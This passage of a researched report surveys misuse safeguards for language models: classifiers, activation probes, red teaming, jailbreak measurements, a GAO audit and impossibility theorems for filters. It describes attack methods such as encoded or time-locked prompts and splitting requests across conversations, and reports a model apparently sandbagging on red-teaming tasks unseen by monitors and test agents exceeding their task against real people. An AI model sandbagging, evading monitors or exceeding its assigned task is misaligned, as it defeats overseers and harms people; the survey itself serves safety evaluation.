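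OpenAI also used a two-stage filter for GPT-5, but its first stage checked for a topic rather than a likely jailbreak. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology, and a second one that used more compute examined the conversations that were.

A test in autumn 2026 showed why OpenAI combines such filters with the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of a set of requests for help evading the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. Earlier models had refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards blocked every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted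 the model's refusals of high-risk requests after its resistance to jailbreaks had declined. SecureBio recommends keeping strong refusals in the model because attackers may get past the classifiers and a company may switch them off for trusted users.

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with two thresholds on requests for help with cyberattacks. It allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and consults a language model if the score is between them. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over a long document can hide a few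 harmful lines, so they designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens instead.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. Google, however, found that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports better results at Reflection AI with a probe that also uses information from earlier in a session. With the probe set to flag no more than 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor in which the language model Kimi K3 read the text. When the team replayed earlier attacks on its own model, Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replay can't show how the attackers would have changed their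 methods once the probe began to stop them.

### What filters leave uncovered

Each filter covers only the subjects its developers have chosen. A filter for CBRN weapons, for example, would not stop a phishing email that impersonates a bank. Developers can add subjects, but each one brings more false alarms, which can outnumber correct alarms if misuse is rare.

Nor do filters, probes included, protect an open-weight model once other people run it.

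The test results depend on the developer's own questions and grading. In the prototype's bounty programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and over 30 on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions might have given a different result. The grader compared each answer with a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers, which rewarded participants for producing long, rambling text. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. The grading could also give a low score to a dangerous answer, such as a short one containing the one fact an attacker lacked.

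## What does red teaming find, and what does it prove?

Developers learn how well their refusals and filters work mainly by attacking them, a practice called red teaming. Red teaming also supplies much of the data that developers use to improve these safeguards.

### From a threat to a retrained model

A red-teaming exercise begins with a specific threat, because "misuse" is too vague to test. The developer decides who the attacker is, what he wants and what would count as success. A company might worry about a fraudster who wants a convincing email that appears to come from a pensioner's bank. The model would then fail if it wrote the email, but not if it only explained in general terms how such frauds work.

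The company next recruits people to attack the model, or trains another model to do it. People may notice kinds of harm that nobody listed, while a model can make thousands of attempts overnight. Because there are so many answers to grade, the grader is often another language model following written criteria. Its mistakes carry over into the next stage. A grader that is too lenient misses failures, and one that is too strict can fill the training data with refusals of harmless requests.

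Developers then add the failures to the training data. If testers obtained 1,000 fraudulent emails, developers can pair 900 of the requests with refusals or safer answers and keep the other 100 for a later test. A model that resists only the 900 attacks it trained on may have learned only to recognise those attacks. Results on the other 100 can still overstate the model's resistance, because attacks by the same testers tend to resemble one another, so a stricter test uses attacks from a different source. Developers should also check that the model still answers harmless requests. They then repeat the red teaming, since the retrained model may have new weaknesses.

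Two papers from 2022 introduced methods that later red teaming followed. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had people attack models of several sizes and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Models trained with RLHF were harder to attack at larger sizes, but the other types tested were not. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to grade the replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot.

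### Models that attack models

Many automated attackers still learn from a content-safety classifier, so they look for harms it can detect. Such an attacker might provoke only profanity, even though the classifier also recognises other harms. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals for which nobody had built a detector.

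In the method the NVIDIA team published in April 2026, a large model reads a description of the goal and writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and criteria for judging the answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, uses the examples and disguises to write an attack. The target model answers, and a judge model applies the criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a proper attempt that fails, and −0.2 for output with no readable attack. Qwen3-8B became an effective attacker even though it had already gone through ordinary safety training.

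The researchers tested the attacker on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. On the kinds of goal used in training, the best version succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B before this training. On goals it had never seen, it succeeded in 29%, compared with 21% before training. Another version, trained only by attacking Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 38% of attempts on the unseen goals.

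Much of the skill therefore seems specific to the goals the attacker practised on. However, the drop from 85% to 29% is not a clean measure of this, because the researchers graded the two sets of goals differently. They used a language model to judge the familiar goals and detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, to judge the unseen ones. These detectors mostly search for fixed patterns, so they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form or mistake an unusual refusal for a success. On some unseen goals, the attackers scored zero because the large model had changed the goal's details so much that the attacks no longer aimed at what the detector checked for.

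Successful attacks from the trained models were also slightly more alike, on average, than those from the untrained one, which is a drawback for a tester who wants to find many different weaknesses. Padmakumar and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on these attacks makes a model safer.

OpenAI already trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It used GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra to ignore planted instructions while still finishing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

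The results of an automated search depend on how hard the attacking model tries. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed when OpenAI used it for safety research such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. So when a model does the testing and finds nothing, the developer also needs evidence that the model tried.

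### One success and no successes

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. It doesn't show how common the weakness is, or whether the model's answer would work in practice.

A test with no successes proves less, because it only puts an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

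(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate of 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

A limit of one in 1,000 is weak for a popular service. If users make a million similar attempts, up to 1,000 could succeed. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million test attempts without a success.

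The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers tried 100 small variations of each of 30 ideas, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 attempts, for which the limit is about 10%.

Even with independent attempts, the limit applies only to attackers who behave like the testers. For example, a lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. A tester who tries 3,000 random combinations has a 74% chance of never opening it. If she fails, she correctly concludes that a random guess works less than once in 1,000 tries. But a thief who can feel a slight click whenever a wheel is in the right place can solve each wheel separately, so he needs at most 40 tries.

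An attacker often gets feedback like this, because some failed attempts come closer than others. He can use what he learns from each attempt to improve the next, so his chance of success can rise as he goes. The 3,000 clean trials put no limit on how fast it rises. Once he finds a universal jailbreak, he can reuse or share it, and the success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100% and stay there until the developer notices.

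### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against a model. It takes few resources, and developers can repeat it exactly to compare two models or to check that new training hasn't brought back an old weakness. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on Astra for that purpose. But the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested, and the results depend on how the attacks were chosen.

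For Astra's static test, attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused when tested without the separate classifiers that protect the public service.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Severe-risk biology | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Moderate violence | 21.6 | 94.7 |
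| Severe violence | 48.3 | 98.3 |

These figures exaggerate the improvement. Attacks built to defeat the older models will make those models score very badly, and a new model with different weaknesses will score better even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' scores don't represent ordinary use. It also used an attacker that played no part in Astra's training to write half the prompts, so Astra's high scores can't come only from training on that attacker's methods.

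An adaptive test lets the attacker read each answer and change strategy. In OpenAI's version, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, against attackers quite unlike those used in training. This result is better evidence than the static scores, but it covers only the attackers that OpenAI built.

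An attacker who gets several attempts is more likely to succeed, even when the attacks are fixed in advance. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 1,810 planted-instruction attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who kept trying and learned from failed attempts would probably succeed more often.

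Designers often test a defence only on attacks made for other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

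### How long an expert needs

If determined experts always get past a model's safeguards eventually, the amount of work they need is a more useful measure than their success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured this work in hours.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and over seven hours in the newer one. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including deliberative alignment, Constitutional Classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information with roughly the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards.

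Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that protection varies widely between subjects and companies. According to The Decoder, the team spent six hours in 2026 developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The table lists these figures.

| System and subject | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Older leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
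| System released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One recent model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| A less protected company's recent model | about 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The GPT-5.5 result suggests that at least one company has extended strong protection beyond biology. It doesn't show whether safeguards against biological misuse have improved since 2025, because it covers a different subject.

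Seven hours is an obstacle for someone acting on impulse, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But it is only about one working day for an organised group, and an attacker has to do the work only once because a universal jailbreak keeps working until the company finds and fixes it. Breaking the older system took 10 minutes because the expert could use an attack that was already public. The work may not stay manual, since AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

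AISI and Gray Swan compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, and found that differences in the science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Some researchers had once hoped that smarter models would resist attacks without special effort, but a company that wants better safeguards apparently has to invest in them directly. Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries, because his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

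### The GAO audit

AISI's testers are specialists who often have a company's cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, ran tests closer to what an ordinary customer could do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid.

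Every chatbot at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with widely known techniques. Each chatbot produced a usable plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

The audit proves that each of the four services had a serious weakness when GAO tested it, but it can't show how often an attacker would succeed. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators assigned each platform to one scenario at random and ran the experiment once. Even if attacks succeeded 47% of the time, all four tests would succeed about one time in twenty. GAO also didn't disclose which platform gave which result, and one run of each is too few to rank them.

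*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators found mistakes about the sites in the plans. The information wasn't new, but GAO is concerned that the chatbots combined it into a plan within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. Measuring that difference properly would require giving a second group the same task with only a search engine. AISI has made this kind of comparison for a laboratory task in virology. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet.

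The companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had used older models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content, but said it couldn't verify the findings.

The audit and AISI's seven-hour result are compatible because companies have put most of their effort into blocking help with biological weapons, and GAO's scenarios were outside that area. AISI needed only about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards on other subjects, so it isn't surprising that GAO's investigators managed it in an afternoon or two. The biology results alone would give a far too optimistic view of the field, but they show an improvement in the best safeguards that the audit doesn't capture.

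The audit also suggests that safeguards should take a user's earlier requests into account. Since the safeguards reacted in every test, each company had some sign that the user was after something dangerous. A system that judges each request separately ignores that sign and lets a persistent user keep trying. OpenAI now has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, and its monitoring covers more of those users' past activity. GAO ran its tests before these changes, so its results can't show how well they work.

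### Who may test, and on whose terms

A company's own staff know its system best and can test it at any stage, but the company wants to release the product. It also chooses the attacks, writes the grading rules and decides what to publish, so even honest staff may overlook a threat that nobody asked them to consider.

Outside testers can correct this, but how much they find depends on their access. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have individual protections switched off. This access makes testing much more efficient. Testers can turn off one layer at a time to find weaknesses in the output filter that the model's refusals would normally hide, and they can read a monitor's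 reasoning to see why it missed an attack.

Real attackers have no such help, so they may need more time than testers with this access. Testing with this access is still the safer test, because a weakness hidden by another layer becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets past that layer. GAO's covert method instead tests what a customer can get from the service as it actually runs, and it needs nobody's permission.

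Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that disliked a result could give less access the next time, and testers know this. AISI's published findings show no evidence that it has softened them, and they report a jailbreak in every system, which is unflattering to the companies. But a company with weak safeguards can avoid the test altogether by refusing access.

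A voluntary test can also end too early. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Outsiders then have to take the company's word that it fixed the problem. An agreement to retest the released version would solve this, though it could cause a delay.

Several testers with different methods are more informative than one. OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. SecureBio then gave GPT-5.6 Sol harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, and that kind of search can miss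 dangerous questions that the model answers without a jailbreak. Some of the gap may also reflect disagreement over which questions a model should refuse.

Independent researchers have the least protection. A company can't easily tell their attacks from real misuse and may close their accounts, as happened to some of GAO's accounts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws.

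Publishing results creates a further conflict, because a detailed report of a jailbreak is useful to attackers. Testers therefore leave much out. AISI's comparison doesn't name the two systems, GAO redacted its results, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) withheld the name of a chatbot that the institute's red team had broken. It is sensible to hide the method, but hiding the company's name also spares it embarrassment and prevents customers from learning which services are poorly protected. Testers could give the company the details at once, then publish its name and how much expert time the jailbreak took after the company has had a chance to fix the flaw. Testers would need a shared scale to make such figures comparable. OpenAI is working on a common jailbreak rating system with industry partners, though it would be better if the companies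 being rated did not write the scale alone.

Testers can cause harm too, especially when they give AI agents real tools. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its work.

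## Is reliable prevention possible in principle?

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Either developers haven't yet built good enough safeguards, or no such safeguard is possible. Several mathematical arguments support the second explanation under certain assumptions. None of them rules out a model that refuses everything, so the difficulty is stopping every harmful answer while still giving the useful ones.

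### Judging a program by what it will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule a filter might enforce. A syntactic rule concerns the form of a text, such as whether it contains a word from a list. A semantic rule concerns its meaning, such as whether a program would damage the computer that runs it. Most safety policies are semantic. *LLM Censorship* argues that semantic rules are undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case.

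The argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of a filter that reads programs and enforces the rule "never open the safe". For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and then opens the safe if Q stops. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q stops, so a perfect filter would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any rule about what programs do, as long as some programs obey the rule and others break it.

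A short, readable program can defeat the filter. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when he wrote. Watching a program run can show that it breaks the rule by opening the safe, but can't show that it never will, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a thousand steps may still open it at the next one.

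*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter for a rule exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks that rule.

| Rule | Is perfect enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Never write a phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by searching the text |
| Never write a false statement of arithmetic | No |
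| Never write a program that would ever take a forbidden action | No |
| Never write a program that takes a forbidden action in its first million steps | Yes, by running it for a million steps |
| Never let a running program take a forbidden action | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| Never write a message that leads its reader to do harm | No, for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory |

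The result in the last row has little bearing on real people, and Amer and colleagues stress that it is not a theorem about persuasion. Undecidability also does not make it hard to recognise an email that impersonates a bank.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and models, because real computers have limited memory and real models write texts of limited length. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists even if nobody could compile it. A time limit also makes the problem solvable, but Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit. Running the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage, may then be simpler.

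When no perfect filter exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Its error rate can still be very low. A finite collection of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what a model writes. A filter that passed only the permitted texts in that collection would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for any rule and any error rate above zero, although no general method can construct them all. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, suggest that most hard cases come from programs designed to defeat the checker.

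A gatekeeper can also avoid judging the hard cases. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, a company could run only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest, including many harmless ones.

### Texts with a second meaning

Another theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does cover texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that the filter has access only to the output, not to the user's choice of encoding. They also assume that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version is forbidden too, because the user can decode it.

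Suppose the filter allows text A and forbids text B of the same length. Some reversible encoding turns B into A. The filter can't distinguish an ordinary A from an encoded B, so it has to forbid A as well. The same argument applies to every other text the filter allows, which means the filter must forbid either everything or nothing.

This doesn't contradict the finding that a perfect filter exists for texts of limited length. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, but in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem a text can become forbidden because of what its reader knows.

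The theorem depends heavily on the filter having no information about the encoding. A filter that also reads the user's request, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, may detect the encoding being set up, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters. Real models also make mistakes when they apply complicated encodings. The theorem does not rule out a service that returns only pre-approved answers, but that service would be little more useful than a large reference book.

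### Harm assembled from permitted parts

Even a filter that classified every answer correctly could miss harm that arises only when answers are combined. In Glukhov and colleagues' notation, a forbidden text w may equal S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where e₁ to eₙ are permitted parts and S is the way they fit together. If a user asks for each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never has the whole text to check.

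However, the user has to know S, which can be most of the knowledge needed. For example, every forbidden text is made of permitted letters, but anyone who could arrange the letters into that text would already know its contents. The danger is greatest when the overall plan is common knowledge but the individual parts require an expert. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and control who has access as well as what each answer contains.

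A later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measures harm by how much an adversary learns instead of whether any answer is forbidden. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leak is

L = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose the question has four possible answers and the adversary starts by guessing, so p₀ is 25%. After ten harmless-looking answers from the model, p₁ is 80%, and the leak is 0.8 × ln(3.2), or about 0.93. If the probability had risen from 0.1% to 0.32%, the ratio would be the same, but the leak would be only about 0.004. Multiplying by p₁ keeps the leak small when the adversary is still almost certainly wrong and so has gained very little.

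If a safeguard keeps the expected leak from any one answer below ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the answers reinforce one another. Ignoring that term, a provider would have to keep the leak from each answer below 0.001 to keep the total from 100 answers below 0.1. One way is to answer only a random fraction of questions. If the worst possible question would leak 0.05, the provider could answer 2% of questions (0.001/0.05) and return nothing for the rest. This guarantees the limit, but wherever the provider used this method, legitimate users would also get answers to only 2% of their questions.

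Differential privacy involves a similar tradeoff, since more noise protects the data better but makes the model less useful. With misuse prevention, the loss of usefulness falls mostly on people whose interests overlap with the adversary's. A more general theorem in the same paper limits what a legitimate user can learn about the dangerous subject itself but allows much more when the user wants something else, so a vaccine developer would lose far more than a poet.

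This way of measuring harm is hard to put into practice. The provider would need to know what adversaries already believe and find the worst of an enormous number of possible combinations of questions. It would also need to link all the questions that one person asks. Monitoring whole accounts would do this, except for people who spread their questions over several accounts or companies.

Even a partial reduction in leakage helps the defender. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs, and the limit is inversely proportional to the amount of information each answer leaks. Halving that amount therefore doubles the minimum number of queries.

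### An unlikely behaviour and a long context

Another argument concerns the model itself. A language model adjusts to the text it has read so far, so a page of rude dialogue makes a rude next line more likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether this adjustment can always bring back a behaviour that training has made rare. They describe the model as a mixture:

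P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Training can make α very small. But each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises its weight according to Bayes' rule. If every sentence adds β units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms, then after n sentences

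ln(odds of P₋) = ln(α / (1 − α)) + nβ

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 0.5, so each sentence is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under the bad behaviour as under the good one. The log-odds of the bad behaviour start at −13.8 and rise by 0.5 with every sentence. The two behaviours are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero, after 13.8/0.5 ≈ 28 sentences. After 37 sentences, the bad behaviour has a probability of about 99%.

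Making the behaviour rarer adds surprisingly little protection. If α were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the two behaviours would become equally likely after about 42 sentences, only 14 more. The full theorem gives a sufficient length of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's average behaviour and the worst behaviour the theorem guarantees. With ε at 0.01 and the original values of α and β, this comes to about 40 sentences.

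Some common precautions only lengthen the text a user needs to make the model misbehave. If the operator begins every conversation with instructions to behave well, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's own polite replies also count as evidence for good behaviour, which the user's text has to outweigh. A provider could also generate 100 answers each time and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds only about nine sentences (ln(100)/0.5).

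Wolf and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF. Nobody can separate a real model into the two components, so they used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for the bad one. For agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the model's behaviour did change after roughly that many. Each sentence provided about five times as much evidence in this model as in one without RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back.

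The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the model reads and that additional sentences keep supplying evidence. If the first sentence supplied 0.5 units and each later one half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 1, let alone 13.8. Wolf and colleagues can relax the second assumption to let the evidence from each successive sentence shrink slowly, but a real model may not behave like a mixture of this kind at all.

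Several safeguards could still work even if the theorem's assumptions hold. A provider can limit the length of the text a model accepts, although a limit of about 40 sentences is far less than most users need. The theorem also covers only models that aren't adjusted while they answer, and Wolf and colleagues recommend steering the activations at that stage. A separate filter could detect a long passage of bad behaviour before the model responds to it. The argument is also much weaker against a model trained on filtered data, because a change in behaviour can't supply facts that the model never learned.

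### A message that the filter can't read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. Such a filter normally uses much less computing power than the model, because it would otherwise be too expensive to run. They use this difference to prove that such a filter can be defeated.

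It relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. A person can create a puzzle quickly, but anyone else has to do a fixed amount of work to open it, and using many computers at once doesn't speed this up. In the original version, the key to the message is the result of squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number each time.

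For a toy example, suppose n is 77 and the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so everyone else has to do the squarings one by one.

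Ball and colleagues prove that a prompt with a message hidden in a puzzle can look exactly like an innocent one to any filter that is much faster than the model. Suppose the puzzle takes ten million steps to solve. A model that can run a hundred million steps per prompt can recover the message, but a filter limited to a million can't. The filter then has to let harmful prompts through or block innocent ones as well.

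However, the theorem proves only that some model exists for which every fast filter fails. Ball and colleagues designed that model to find and open the puzzles, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way, or how often a real filter would fail. Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses which seem artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a related group has since exploited the same gap in computing power in several commercial systems.

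The proof also depends on unproved assumptions. A quantum computer could break the original puzzles, though newer versions use problems that may resist one. Another version of the theorem, which applies even to much more powerful filters, assumes that public-key encryption is secure and that the model cooperates with the attacker. *AI could end encryption as we know it*, a post from the think tank FAI, calls the fundamental security of public-key encryption an open mathematical question.

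The result about prompts does not rule out a filter on the model's answers, provided the filter can recognise the harm in them. Ball and colleagues prove separately that such an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that nobody can efficiently recognise from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is plain from the words. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this theorem within a broader cryptographic framework.

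Both theorems apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. If a model has decoded a hidden message and is acting on it, its activations probably carry some trace of the message, and a probe can look for that trace without decoding the message again. This is a good reason to build filters that read activations, but it doesn't prove that they work, and adaptive attacks have succeeded against some of them. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment, so safety has to be part of the model.

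### Claims that go further than the proofs

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof, which adapts Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and he argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for most of them. If a checker could prove it for some x, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find that one and print x. When n is large, this program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore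 never prove such a statement for large n, even when it is true.

This argument shows a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, but not that a harmful prompt will get past the checker. A filter that blocks every prompt can't prove those statements about program length either, yet no harmful prompt gets past it. Vassilev also extends the theorem to prompts of limited length, but a complete list of forbidden prompts then exists in principle, so a perfect filter does too. His practical advice is sensible but doesn't depend on the theorem.

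Another recent result, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), covers defences that process each prompt before the model sees it, leave useful prompts usable, and are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prompt causes only a tiny change in the defence's output. It therefore doesn't cover filters that either allow or block a prompt. The paper also excludes safety training, combinations of defences, and human review, and it warns against concluding that defence is futile.

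### Raising the attacker's cost

Computer security researchers have known of similar results for decades. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus, but companies still use antivirus software because it stops most of the viruses people send. Manufacturers rate safes by how long they resist an expert with tools. AISI similarly measures how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak for a language model.

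On this view, a safeguard succeeds if it achieves the goal Vassilev described to NIST, a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and systems that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. None of the theorems rules out reaching that state. Most of them prove that a bad input exists but don't establish how hard it would be for a real person to find one.

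But language models still fall far short of ordinary security. Adding ten bits to an encryption key makes it about 1,000 times harder to guess, with almost no extra work for the defender. In Wolf and colleagues' model, if a behaviour is made 1,000 times rarer, the attacker needs to add only 14 sentences to the prompt.

A low average error rate can also hide a large expected loss. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least

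a × s × ℓ

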